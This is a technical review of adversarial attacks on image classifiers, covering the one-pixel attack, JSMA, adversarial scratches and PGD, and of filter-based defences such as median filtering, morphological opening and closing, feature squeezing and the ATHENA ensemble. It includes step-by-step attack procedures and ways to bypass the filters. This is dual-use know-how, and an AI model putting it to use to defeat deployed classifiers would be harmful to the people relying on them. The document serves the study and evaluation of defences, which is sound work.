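The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel to any colour. Su and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, put its early success rates at up to 68% on CIFAR-10 and around 16% on ImageNet. The attacker needs the classifier's output probabilities but no gradients. Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt (2023), in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, ran it as follows:

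1. Create 400 candidates, each consisting of two coordinates and three colour values.
2. Make a rival for each candidate by combining three others, a, b and c, as a + F(b − c), where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
3. Try both on the image and keep whichever gives the correct class the lower probability.
4. Repeat for 100 generations, or stop once that probability falls below 5%.

The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) uses gradients to calculate how changing each pixel would affect the score of a chosen wrong class and the scores of all the other classes. The attacker makes a large change to the pixels that best favour the wrong class, recalculates, and repeats this until the classifier gives that class or the pixel budget runs out. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with a perturbation of many pixels and repeatedly restores the least important ones.

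These attacks differ in how isolated their altered pixels are likely to be. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed about 2% of the pixels and JSMA changed 8% to 10%. If an attacker picked 2% of the pixels at random, about 15% of those pixels would touch another altered pixel. At 8%, about half would. Attackers don't pick at random, so the altered pixels may form larger clusters than this suggests. The case of a single isolated pixel therefore describes JSMA less well than it describes the one-pixel attack.

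### The median filter in feature squeezing

Feature squeezing simplifies an image so that many slightly different inputs become the same one. Xu and colleagues tested several such methods, including median filters, on attacks computed without knowledge of the filter. For each attack, they used 100 images that the network had originally classified correctly. The ranges below cover two choices of target class.

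| Dataset and median window | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | Accuracy under JSMA | Clean accuracy, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 36–39% | 56–62% | 99.43%, 99.28% |
| MNIST, 3×3 | 59–67% | 79–82% | 99.43%, 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 85–88% | 76–84% | 94.84%, 89.29% |
| ImageNet, 2×2 | 85% | Not tested | 69.70%, 65.40% |
| ImageNet, 3×3 | 79–81% | Not tested | 69.70%, 62.10% |

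Without a filter, accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0% on all three datasets. Under JSMA it was 27% to 40% on MNIST and 0% on CIFAR-10. The median filter therefore undid most of these attacks on colour images, but it lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Reducing the number of brightness levels, which processes each pixel independently, left accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST at 0%. These results are mildly encouraging for opening and closing, which compare neighbouring pixels as the median does.

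The 2×2 median in these tests favored bright pixels over dark ones. A window of four pixels has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues always took the greater, so two white pixels in a window make the output white even if the other two are black. Two touching white pixels can therefore leave a white pixel behind, whereas an opening with a 2×2 square would remove any such pair from a flat background. The bias may partly explain the poor 2×2 results on MNIST, where most of the background is black and an attacker has more room to add white. But an opening would also erase real strokes one pixel wide, so removing more specks would not necessarily improve accuracy.

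### Flagging an image when the predictions disagree

Xu and colleagues proposed classifying each image twice, before and after filtering, and rejecting it if the predictions differ too much, rather than relying on a filter alone. They measured the difference by adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If a classifier gives a picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, and gives the filtered picture 20% and 80%, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

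They set the threshold using only clean images, choosing a value that at most 5% of them exceeded. With the 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10, the threshold was about 1.13, so the detector would reject the cat picture. The detector caught 98% to 100% of the successful examples from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack and 84% to 89% of those from JSMA.

A detector can combine several filters by taking the highest of their scores. The best combinations, all of which included a 2×2 median, caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. These figures cover both dense and sparse attacks. The detectors also rejected 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of clean images on the same datasets. If 10 of 10,000 incoming images were adversarial, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch eight or nine of them and raise about 490 false alarms.

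An opening or a closing could replace the median filter in a feature-squeezing detector, which compares the classifier's predictions before and after filtering. The detector would miss any adversarial image that the filter leaves unchanged, because the two predictions would be identical and the image would score zero. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger versions of existing attacks already bypass the original joint detector.

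### Scratches

Isolated pixels are hard to reproduce on a physical object, and later attackers tried connected shapes. In *Adversarial Scratches*, Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022) drew smooth curves one pixel wide in fully saturated colours. They searched for the best position, shape and colour using only the classifier's output scores. With three curves of at most 133 pixels each, they fooled a ResNet-50 on 97.9% of the ImageNet images they attacked. Half of the successful attacks needed about 27 queries or fewer.

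They then passed the successful examples through a 3×3 median filter on each colour channel separately. The network again labelled 77.1% of them correctly, compared with 41.4% with the best JPEG setting. On 1,000 clean images, the filter lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 73.0%. Giulivi and colleagues considered this a minor loss given the recovery rate, though someone who rarely faces attacks might disagree. They computed the curves without the filter.

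The fit condition implies that a 3×3 opening and closing should also remove most of a curve one pixel wide, except perhaps where curves cross or run along a real edge. The filters would differ more on a straight scratch two pixels wide, which the median leaves almost intact but the opening and closing removes. A straight scratch three pixels wide passes through both filters. Giulivi and colleagues warn that filtering may not work against extended versions of their attack.

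Giulivi and colleagues also compared their three scratches, which had an L0 budget of 399 pixels, with square patches of 20×20 pixels, which had a budget of 400. A 3×3 opening would leave a uniformly coloured patch of that size unchanged.

### Removing the pixel without restoring the label

Arvidsson and colleagues tested a 3×3 median filter against the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. One of their convolutional networks correctly classified 801 of 1,000 images, and the attack changed the label of 358 of these. After filtering, the network classified 203 of the 358 correctly, or 57%. Across their networks, the filter restored the correct label for about half of such images on average.

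This figure is surprisingly low, because a 3×3 median nearly always removes a single outlying pixel. The filter probably changed the rest of the picture enough to cause errors of its own. Images that one pixel can push into another class are likely to lie close to a decision boundary, where other small changes can also change the label. Adding random noise, which does not remove the altered pixel, still restored 160 of the 358 labels, so some of the median's success may come from disturbing the image in general rather than from removing that pixel. An opening and closing could cause similar errors on 32×32 images, where a 3×3 square removes many real details. Arvidsson and colleagues also saw the defences turn some correct labels into wrong ones when the attack had failed, but they left those cases out of their results.

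Selective filters have done better. Arvidsson and colleagues cite a method by Tso and colleagues that replaces a pixel only if it differs too much from its neighbours, with protection rates of 90% to 92% against attacks on 1 to 15 pixels. A designer could make opening and closing selective too, by replacing only the pixels where the top-hat or bottom-hat is large. This would spare faint texture but still delete small details with strong contrast, and an attacker could evade the filter by keeping each change just below the threshold.

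Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel and similarly sparse attacks and concluded that compression, resizing or denoising can weaken or neutralise a one-pixel perturbation. The highest rate they list for a filtering method is 98.6% on CIFAR-10, for a learned denoiser applied only to selected patches. The review should not be used as evidence for the median filter, because it attributes an AUC of 0.982 (a measure of how well a classifier separates classes) to spatial smoothing. In Arvidsson and colleagues' paper, a network trained on rotated, shifted and zoomed images achieved that figure on clean images. Nearly all the evidence also comes from convolutional networks. None of the 32 studies measured whether vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are harder to fool with one pixel.

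The review does not list opening or closing among the defences, and there seems to be no published accuracy figure for either filter under a sparse attack. The closest result is for dilation alone. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) trained separate classifiers on differently transformed MNIST digits, and the one trained on dilated digits correctly labelled a sample JSMA image. They do not list the one-pixel attack among those it handled. A single image is weak evidence, and dilation enlarges white specks, so the correct label probably came more from the retraining than from removing the perturbation.

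## What the filters do to faint changes spread over the whole image

A dense perturbation leaves no unchanged background, so the rule for isolated specks does not apply, and the effect of an opening depends mostly on the underlying image. On a flat area, a 3×3 opening turns random changes into an almost uniform darkening, while on strong texture it lets many of them through at full strength. Both results are derivations about pixel values. The evidence below about classifier labels comes from related filters.

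### The largest change cannot grow

Suppose the attacker changes every pixel of an image x by at most ε. The attacked image x + δ then lies between x − ε and x + ε at every pixel. Opening preserves order, so O(x + δ) lies between O(x − ε) and O(x + ε). It also commutes with added constants, so those two limits equal O(x) − ε and O(x) + ε. Therefore:

O(x) − ε ≤ O(x + δ) ≤ O(x) + ε

No pixel value in the opened image changes by more than ε. The same bound holds for closing, and therefore for any sequence of openings and closings.

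This is a special case of a result in Gaubert and Gunawardena's *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem for Homogeneous, Monotone Functions*, that no function with these two properties enlarges an L∞ difference. They also cite a converse by Crandall and Tartar: a function that commutes with added constants and never enlarges an L∞ difference must preserve order. Median and averaging filters also have both properties, so the bound is no reason to prefer an opening to either of them.

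The filter never enlarges an L∞ perturbation, but it isn't guaranteed to shrink one. For example, adding the same amount to every pixel shifts the opened image by that amount.

The bound implies that if the classifier is correct on every image within ε of the opened image, the filtered system is correct on every image within ε of the original. An ordinary classifier has almost no such robustness at ε = 8/255, so the bound rarely guarantees a correct answer there. The bound also holds only for the L∞ norm. If an attacker lowers one pixel of an isolated bright 3×3 block by eight levels, the opening lowers all nine by eight levels, which triples the L2 norm of the change.

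### Random changes on a flat background

A perturbation might raise or lower each pixel of a wall of uniform level b by ε, independently and with equal probability. Erosion with a 3×3 square then leaves a pixel at b + ε only if all nine pixels in its window were raised, which has probability 1/512. Otherwise, the eroded pixel is at b − ε.

The dilation then restores some bright pixels. A pixel of the opened image is at b + ε if every pixel in at least one of the nine squares covering it was raised. Each square has a 1/512 chance of this, so the probability is at most 9/512, or about 1.8%. The exact probability is about 1.5%, because the sum double-counts cases where two overlapping squares are both bright.

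Smaller structuring elements flatten the noise much less. The first row of this table comes from the exact formulas for one-dimensional openings in *Calculating the output distribution of stack filters that are erosion-dilation cascades* (Anguelov, Butler and colleagues, 2010). The other two rows come from counting overlapping squares.

| Structuring element | Pixels still at b + ε after the opening |
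|---|---|
| Line of three pixels | 25% |
| 2×2 square | 18.6% |
| 3×3 square | 1.5% |

The 3×3 opening leaves the wall darker by ε almost everywhere, except for a few bright blocks. A closing afterwards changes little because the dark pixels form a nearly unbroken field. If the closing comes first, the wall ends up brighter by ε almost everywhere. At ε = 8/255, the two orders give walls that differ by about 16 levels.

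In this example, every pixel still differs from b by exactly ε after filtering, so the perturbation's L∞ and L2 norms are unchanged, but its pattern of signs has nearly gone. The best perturbation at 8/255 raised the score of the earlier weighted-sum classifier by 15.7. If the signs of the classifier's weights are random, so are the signs of that perturbation. After a 3×3 opening of a flat image with this perturbation added, the average rise is only about 0.5, because positive and negative weights almost cancel over the darkened area.

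Trained networks also tend to tolerate a change in overall brightness. A standard CIFAR-10 network was 96.3% accurate on clean images and 94.9% accurate on images with altered brightness (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*).

Real adversarial patterns, however, are not independent noise. An attacker computes them from the network's gradient, and the network's filters span several pixels, so changes to neighbouring pixels are likely to be related. The changes also depend on the image. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) compares perturbations with the image's Laplacian response, which measures how far each pixel differs from its eight neighbours, and finds a correlation that independent noise would not show. The 1.5% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real attack. For example, the filter would make a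 checkerboard of +ε and −ε uniform but leave 3×3 blocks of +ε intact.

### Textured areas

An opening computes only minima and maxima, so it copies every output value from some input pixel. The perturbation can affect the output by changing that pixel's value or by changing which pixel the opening copies.

The second effect disappears where nearby pixels differ enough in value. An attacker can bring two pixels' values closer by at most 2ε, by raising one and lowering the other. If the values start more than 2ε apart, the darker pixel stays darker. Where this holds for all the pixels that the opening compares, the opening copies the same pixel as before, along with its full perturbation.

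Here is an example with a three-pixel line and a budget of eight levels:

Clean row: 30 70 110 150 190 130 90 50

Attacked row: 38 78 102 142 198 138 82 58

The clean values are all at least 20 levels apart, so the attack cannot change their order. The table shows the four middle pixels, whose opened values depend only on pixels in the row.

| Clean value | Attacker's change | Opened clean value | Opened attacked value | Change after opening | Change after a three-pixel average |
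|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −8 | 110 | 102 | −8 | −2.7 |
| 150 | −8 | 130 | 138 | +8 | −2.7 |
| 190 | +8 | 130 | 138 | +8 | +2.7 |
| 130 | +8 | 130 | 138 | +8 | +2.7 |

The opening keeps the 110 and replaces the peak pixels, 150 and 190, with copies of the neighbouring 130. The changes to those two pixels vanish, and the change to the 130 appears three times. All four output pixels still move by the full eight levels, although one moves in the opposite direction to the one the attacker chose.

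Few real neighbourhoods are as well separated as this row. At a budget of 8/255, the values must be at least 17 levels apart, and an 8-bit image can have only 16 such values. A 3×3 opening compares 25 pixels, so they cannot all be separated. At 4/255, 29 values fit, so separating all 25 pixels is possible but still unlikely.

Fortunately for the attacker, only some of the comparisons matter. Suppose the opening copies pixel q because q is the darkest pixel of the brightest square covering p. The copy is secure if two conditions hold:

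- Every other pixel in that square is brighter than q by more than 2ε.
- Every other square covering p contains q itself, or a pixel darker than q by more than 2ε.

Strong edges and coarse, high-contrast texture such as gravel should meet these conditions more often than skin or sky. Most photographs contain both kinds of area, so an opening will flatten the perturbation in some places and pass or rearrange it in others.

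### Why an attack may weaken without the weakness disappearing

An attacker who doesn't know about the filter chooses each pixel's change based on the classifier's gradient at that pixel. In flat areas, the opening replaces many of these changes with one common shift. In textured areas, it moves some of them to neighbouring pixels, where they may have the opposite effect on the classifier. Both effects can lower the loss, and some images will return to their correct label.

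But a small remainder of the pattern can be enough to cause an error. In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images by deleting parts of the perturbation itself. No real defence can do this, because it has no access to the perturbation separately from the image. Their ResNet-152 had a clean accuracy of 79%, which FGSM with a budget of eight levels reduced to 11%. Deleting the changes at a random half of the positions barely helped, and deleting 80% of them raised accuracy only to 17%.

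The weighted-sum classifier shows why. If a fifth of the changes remain and still match the signs of their weights, they raise the score by about 3.1, far more than random changes to every pixel typically would. These accuracy figures do not apply directly to an opening, because it rearranges changes as well as removing them. But they suggest that flattening the perturbation over most of a photograph may not be enough if the textured parts still contain a well-aligned pattern.

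Even if the filter defeats every perturbation from an attack designed without knowledge of it, other perturbations may still succeed. Small changes to the opened image can still cause misclassification, and the attacker needs only one that can be produced by changing the image before filtering. An attacker who knows the structuring element can work out which pixels the opening copies and choose their changes accordingly.

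### Comparison with averaging

A 3×3 averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of nine values. It is linear, so it changes a perturbation in the same way on a blank wall as on gravel. If each pixel is raised or lowered by eight levels at random, with equal probability, averaging reduces the mean size of the change to about 2.2 levels. On a flat background, an opening leaves the changes at eight levels but gives nearly all of them the same sign.

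For the weighted-sum classifier with random signs, averaging reduces the attacker's gain from 15.7 to about 1.7 on any image. The opening reduces it further on a flat image, to about 0.5. But where the opening leaves pixels unchanged, it removes none of their contribution to the gain, whereas averaging would remove eight ninths of it.

Averaging also reduces the variance of random noise more than a median or an opening and closing does. For noise spread evenly over an interval, Anguelov and colleagues give reduction factors of 3 for a three-point average, 5/3 for a three-point median and 1.293 for an opening and closing with two-pixel elements. They describe these as reductions in standard deviation, but the first two figures are correct only for variance.

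Averaging is not a secure defence, despite its better noise reduction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested a 3×3 average against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. When the attack did not account for the filter, the blur restored the correct label for 80% of the low-confidence examples, though stronger examples survived if the attacker tripled the distortion. But when the attack did account for the blur, it needed no extra distortion. An opening tested only against attacks that don't account for it could also look more secure than it is.

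### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

Many filtering defences are based on the assumption that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, in which high-frequency waves alternate within a few pixels and low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture. If perturbations were mostly high-frequency, a filter that removed fine detail would remove most of them. People might defend an opening with the same argument, although it does not select by frequency, since it keeps the sharp edges of large objects.

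Tests in which the attacker doesn't know about the filter give the premise some support. *Low-Pass Image Filtering to Achieve Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a Gaussian blur placed in front of networks trained on blurred images. Against FGSM attacks computed without the filter, the blur reduced the error rate by a factor of at least 1.4 in every test. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues filtered images attacked with PGD and gradually let higher frequencies back in. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to 0%.

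Part of the disagreement comes from what "high-frequency" means. Photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency looks high-frequency by comparison. Yin and colleagues found roughly this even spread for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. Chen and colleagues' spectra show the ratio of attacked to clean images, which emphasises the frequencies where clean images are weak. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that damage to a wave's phase, meaning its position, grows with frequency. The same caution applies to this result, because a given disturbance shifts a weak wave more than a strong one.

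The frequencies of adversarial perturbations also depend on the data and the network. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, call the idea that these perturbations are high-frequency noise a "common misconception". For normally trained networks, they found that PGD concentrated on higher frequencies on CIFAR-10 but on low to middle ones on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues found that much of the effect of attacks on vision transformers came from low and middle frequencies. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, moves the perturbations towards low frequencies. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, saw a similar shift on CIFAR-10.

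The perturbations an attack usually finds are also a poor guide to which others would work. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) argues that searches over all pixels almost always find high-frequency solutions because there are so many of them. A search restricted to low frequencies still found plenty of adversarial images, with far fewer queries.

Other experiments remove or restrict one part of the spectrum:

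- Niu and colleagues split PGD perturbations into one coarse band and three fine ones. At a budget of eight levels, removing the coarse band raised accuracy from 0% to only 2%, and removing all the fine bands was not enough either. The finest diagonal detail did little harm alone, leaving accuracy at 70%.
- *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stay harmful after either a low-pass or a high-pass filter.
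- *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) describes PGD attacks on vision-language models at 8/255. They succeeded on 79% of 400 samples with low frequencies alone and on 82% with high frequencies alone.

Openings and closings do little to remove low-frequency perturbations. Each output pixel of a 3×3 opening or closing depends on 25 input pixels. The argument for the L∞ bound also works locally, so the change in an output pixel lies between the smallest and largest perturbation among those 25. Suppose the attacker adds vertical stripes that rise and fall smoothly by eight levels over a wavelength of 64 pixels. Within two pixels of any point, the perturbation varies by less than two levels from its value there. Both filters therefore leave the stripes almost unchanged, whether the image is flat or textured.

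The median filter has the same local bound. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked the four best defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet pictures. Each defence preprocessed the image, in one case with median smoothing, before passing it to an adversarially trained network. They used a budget of 16/255 and kept only the lowest 18% of the frequency components. They computed the perturbations without the preprocessing, yet it gave almost no extra protection. These perturbations were visible, and some of their waves were under five pixels long, much finer than the stripes above. Low frequencies gave no comparable advantage on CIFAR-10, whose 32×32 images have less room for slow waves.

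## Published tests of morphological filters in front of a classifier

Researchers have tested opening and closing against adversarial attacks mainly in large ensembles, where many classifiers vote and each sees a differently transformed image. Two papers from 2020 report such tests. Neither gives a separate accuracy for opening or closing or includes an attack aimed specifically at those filters, but some of the published figures limit how much the two filters can have contributed.

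### How ATHENA uses the filters

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, built ATHENA, an ensemble of 72 classifiers for MNIST digits. For each of 72 image transformations they did the following:

1. Apply the transformation to every training image.
2. Train a new convolutional network on the transformed images.
3. At test time, apply the same transformation to the incoming image and let that network classify it.

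Each pairing of a transformation with its own network is called a weak defence. The ensemble combines the outputs of all 72 weak defences, for example by majority vote or by averaging the class probabilities. It can also pick one weak defence at random, in which case the expected accuracy is the average over all of them.

Five of the transformations are morphological: erosion, dilation, opening, closing and the gradient, which is the dilation minus the erosion and outlines objects. The list also includes "minimum" and "maximum" filters, which are equivalent to erosion and dilation if their windows are plain squares. The rest include rotations, shifts, added noise, blurring and JPEG compression. A later version of the paper adds an ensemble of 22 weak defences for CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32 photographs in 100 classes. This smaller ensemble includes erosion, dilation, opening and closing.

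### Attacks that ignored the filters

Most of the tests used attacks that did not take the filter into account. Meng and colleagues computed adversarial digits on a classifier trained on untransformed images, then passed them to the weak defences. They used nine attack methods at three strengths each, and the table shows the results for two of the methods. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and steps across it. Its overshoot setting controls how far past the boundary it goes.

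| Attack on MNIST | The 72 weak defences | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | 12 below 70% accuracy | Above 90% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 47 below 50% | Above 75% |
| DeepFool, overshoot 8 | 28 below 70% | Above 80% |
| DeepFool, overshoot 20 | 65 below 50% | None above 50% |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy was 28.45% under the weaker of these FGSM attacks and 11.15% under the stronger one. The ensembles did much better, but many single transformations failed. Opening and closing may or may not have been among the failures. The paper plots one point for each weak defence and colours the points by category, so readers can't tell the five morphological transformations apart.

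Dilation is the only morphological filter with named results. Besides the JSMA digit mentioned earlier, the network trained on dilated digits correctly labelled one sample each from FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and two other iterative methods.

The paper does not give the sizes of the structuring elements either, and neither does the project page, *ATHENA is a Framework for Building Adversarial Defense*, by Meng, Su and colleagues. But the page links to the code, the trained networks and the adversarial images, so someone could probably compute the missing accuracies without training anything new.

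### Did the filter help, or only the new network?

Under the strongest setting of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, the ordinary classifier was 12.78% accurate, while the worst of the 72 weak defences was 92.83% accurate. The opening and closing defences were among the 72, so each was at least 92.83% accurate.

The results for other transformations make this weaker evidence for the filters. For one comparison under this attack, Meng and colleagues picked a weak defence from the top three, one from the middle and one from the bottom three. The best of these flipped the digit both horizontally and vertically, and the worst was the minimum filter. A flip moves the perturbation along with the digit without removing any of it, so the high accuracy probably came from using a different network that the attacker had not optimised against.

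Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) support this explanation in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*. They trained 14 networks on flipped, rotated or shifted MNIST digits. Adversarial digits computed on an ordinary network with Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled these networks only 8% of the time on average, although none of the 14 transformations filters anything out. PGD examples fooled them 66% of the time. A test of an opening under Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore needs a second network, trained on unfiltered images, as a control. If that network also recovers more than 90% of the labels, little of the recovery can be credited to the opening.

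ATHENA's tests also used small perturbation budgets. The PGD attacks on MNIST used ε between 0.075 and 0.11, about a third of the 0.3 that Liao and colleagues used. On CIFAR-100, ε ranged from 0.0015 to 0.015, or from less than half a brightness level to about four, compared with the eight common in other work. Meng and colleagues state that their ensembles outperformed adversarial training and randomised smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an image) in all such tests. But the comparison favours ATHENA, because adversarial training is meant to withstand attackers who know the network, and these attackers did not know about ATHENA.

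### Attacks through queries

In another set of tests, the attacker could query ATHENA but had no access to its internals. Meng and colleagues collected the ensemble's labels for between 50 and 1,000 digits, trained a substitute network on them, and computed attacks on the substitute. Nine attack methods and four query budgets gave 36 sets of adversarial digits. The majority vote stayed above 70% accuracy on 28 of the sets and above 50% on 33. Its accuracy generally fell as the number of queries rose.

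The ATHENA paper measured the benefit as the gap between the ensemble's accuracy and that of the substitute network used to compute the attack. This gap averaged about 65 percentage points for the four ensembles that did not choose at random. It overstates the protection, because a perturbation computed on one network nearly always harms that network most. An undefended classifier attacked in the same way is a better baseline, and the project page reports that fewer examples transferred to ATHENA than to that classifier.

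Substitute networks have another weakness as a test of filters. The substitute was an ordinary network with no opening or closing in front of it, so it could learn the ensemble's labels without learning which small details the filters delete.

HopSkipJump avoids this problem by using the labels that the defended system itself returns. It starts from an image that the system already misclassifies, moves it towards the original, and uses those labels to estimate the direction of the decision boundary. Meng and colleagues found that the resulting adversarial images stayed much further from the originals for ATHENA than for the undefended classifier, and that extra queries reduced the distance less. This is the more informative of the two query tests, but it still measures the whole vote, and opening and closing account for only two of the 22 votes on CIFAR-100 and two of the 72 on MNIST.

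### ATHENA under white-box attack

For a white-box test, Meng and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every transformation, every network and the voting rule. Their greedy attack works as follows:

1. Pick a weak defence at random from those that still give the correct label.
2. Compute an FGSM perturbation for it and add this to the image.
3. Check which weak defences the new image fools.
4. Repeat until enough have failed, or stop if the total distortion exceeds a limit.

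On MNIST, an attack counts as successful when it fools 65 of the 72 weak defences, or 90%. The threshold is this high because the fooled networks may disagree about the wrong label, so fooling fewer might not change the vote. A successful attack can therefore leave seven weak defences correct, possibly including the opening and the closing.

Distortion is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 norm of the image. On MNIST, the distortion limits ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. The majority vote's accuracy stayed above 90% at the tightest limits but fell to 6% at the loosest, where the average distortion was 0.85.

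The high accuracy at tight distortion limits is partly an artefact of the attack's step size. Each FGSM step used ε = 0.1, which gives a distortion of roughly 0.3, judging from the 0.84 that Meng and colleagues report for ε = 0.3. With a limit of 0.1 or 0.2, the first step would usually exceed the limit, and their pseudocode then returns the original image. Smaller steps would have altered the image while staying within the limit.

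The later version of the paper reports that on CIFAR-100, the greedy attack fooled the majority vote on 7.4% of images at the smallest distortion limit, 0.05, and 71.8% at the largest, 0.275. For a picture whose root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, these limits correspond to uniform changes of about six and 35 brightness levels. The smallest is thus close to the usual budget of 8/255, while a change at the largest would be plainly visible. However, each step changed a pixel by up to 0.01, so the attacker could take only about two to six steps before reaching the smallest limit. PGD usually takes at least ten, all against the same loss. The 7.4% figure may therefore reflect the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the ensemble.

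Meng and colleagues read these results as encouraging, for two reasons:

- **Cost.** At the loosest limit on MNIST, one adversarial digit took about 610 seconds, 290 times the cost without the defence. The project page gives a factor of 310 and predicts that attackers facing larger ensembles "will eventually give up".
- **Visibility.** A separate detector flagged 89.8% of the white-box examples on MNIST. Combined with the vote, it kept accuracy above 90% at every limit except 0.7.

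Neither reason is very convincing. Ten minutes on a desktop processor is not long for someone who needs only one image to succeed, and a better attack might be faster. The 89.8% was measured against a greedy attacker that did not try to evade the detector.

The project page also describes an optimisation-based attack that uses a sample of the weak defences. According to Meng and colleagues, an attacker with access to more of these defences could attack more successfully "without even increasing the perturbations", though this would take more computation. This weakens the argument from visibility, because it means the greedy attack's large distortions were not always necessary.

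### A second test of the same transformations

Liao and colleagues reused the 72 transformations to test whether ATHENA's robustness came from the transformations or from combining many networks. They classed 14 as reversible (the flips, rotations and shifts) and the other 58 as irreversible. All five morphological transformations are in the irreversible group, since many different images have the same opening.

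They designed two adaptive attacks for the reversible ensemble. The first targets the network whose adversarial examples transfer best to the others. It transforms the image, computes the perturbation, and then undoes the transformation. The second does this for every network that still gives the correct label, combines the perturbations, and repeats. They did not apply either attack to irreversible transformations, which cannot be undone. But an attacker does not have to undo an opening, and needs only a usable estimate of how the opening's output responds to its input, as in BPDA.

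Liao and colleagues therefore tested the irreversible ensembles only on adversarial images computed on an ordinary network. They drew 14, 28, 42 or 56 irreversible transformations at random, five times for each number, and averaged the results. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote for the smallest and largest ensembles. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.3. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

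| Dataset and ensemble | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 14 reversible | 99.70% | 69.44% | 33.24% | 98.58% |
| MNIST, 14 irreversible | 99.66% | 76.08% | 50.81% | 99.59% |
| MNIST, 56 irreversible | 99.70% | 77.77% | 48.92% | 99.65% |
| FashionMNIST, 14 reversible | 93.16% | 24.42% | 9.20% | 92.82% |
| FashionMNIST, 14 irreversible | 92.08% | 23.55% | 11.94% | 91.55% |
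| FashionMNIST, 56 irreversible | 92.56% | 24.19% | 10.77% | 92.01% |

On MNIST, the irreversible transformations raised accuracy under PGD by about 17 percentage points, and adding more of them made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes mainly from these transformations rather than from the number of networks, and that it falls well short of ATHENA's published results. The second conclusion needs qualifying because their PGD budget was about three times ATHENA's. Where the budgets match, the two papers' results are quite close. Under FGSM at 0.3, ATHENA's ensembles were above 75% and the 56 irreversible transformations reached 77.77%.

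The first conclusion doesn't carry over to FashionMNIST. The irreversible ensembles had an accuracy of 11% to 13% under PGD, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes. They beat the reversible ensemble by less than four percentage points. Images of clothing have more grey texture than a white digit on black, which may make a dense perturbation more effective, but the experiment did not test this.

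These averages provide little information about opening or closing. A random draw of 14 from the 58 irreversible transformations has a 57% chance of containing neither filter. Nearly all draws of 56 contain both, but they contribute only two votes among many. The random-choice ensemble gives the closest estimate of a typical single filter's accuracy, which was between 37% and 44% under PGD on MNIST for the irreversible groups. This estimate is rough, since one mixed ensemble scored 55.30% with random choice, while the reversible and irreversible groups of the same size scored 34.26% and 36.68%.

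These figures would very likely be lower under an adaptive attack. The reversible ensemble's accuracy, for example, fell from 33.24% when the PGD examples came from an ordinary network to 16.74% when they came from the best-chosen member of the ensemble. The combined-perturbation attack reduced accuracy to a similar level with about half the distortion. Nobody has published an adaptive-attack figure for the irreversible group, so the 50% on MNIST remains an untested upper limit.

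### Clean accuracy and retraining

In ATHENA's MNIST tests, 71 of the 72 weak defences classified more than 98% of clean digits correctly and the other classified 96% correctly, compared with 98.91% for the ordinary classifier. The networks trained on opened and closed digits therefore each lost at most about three percentage points of clean accuracy, and probably less than one.

These networks were trained only on transformed digits, and Meng and colleagues do not report results for the same filters in front of the ordinary classifier. Accuracy may have dropped only slightly because retraining recovered most of the loss, or because the structuring elements were too small to do much damage. We can't distinguish these explanations without knowing the element size.

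Retraining should help, because a network that has learned from opened digits no longer depends on thin strokes that the opening will delete, and it can learn to recognize strokes that the opening has dimmed. Guo and colleagues found that their input transformations, none of them morphological, worked better with networks trained on transformed images. But retraining cannot restore what the filter has erased. If an opening with a 3×3 square turns both a thin 1 and a thin 7 into black images, no classifier can tell them apart.

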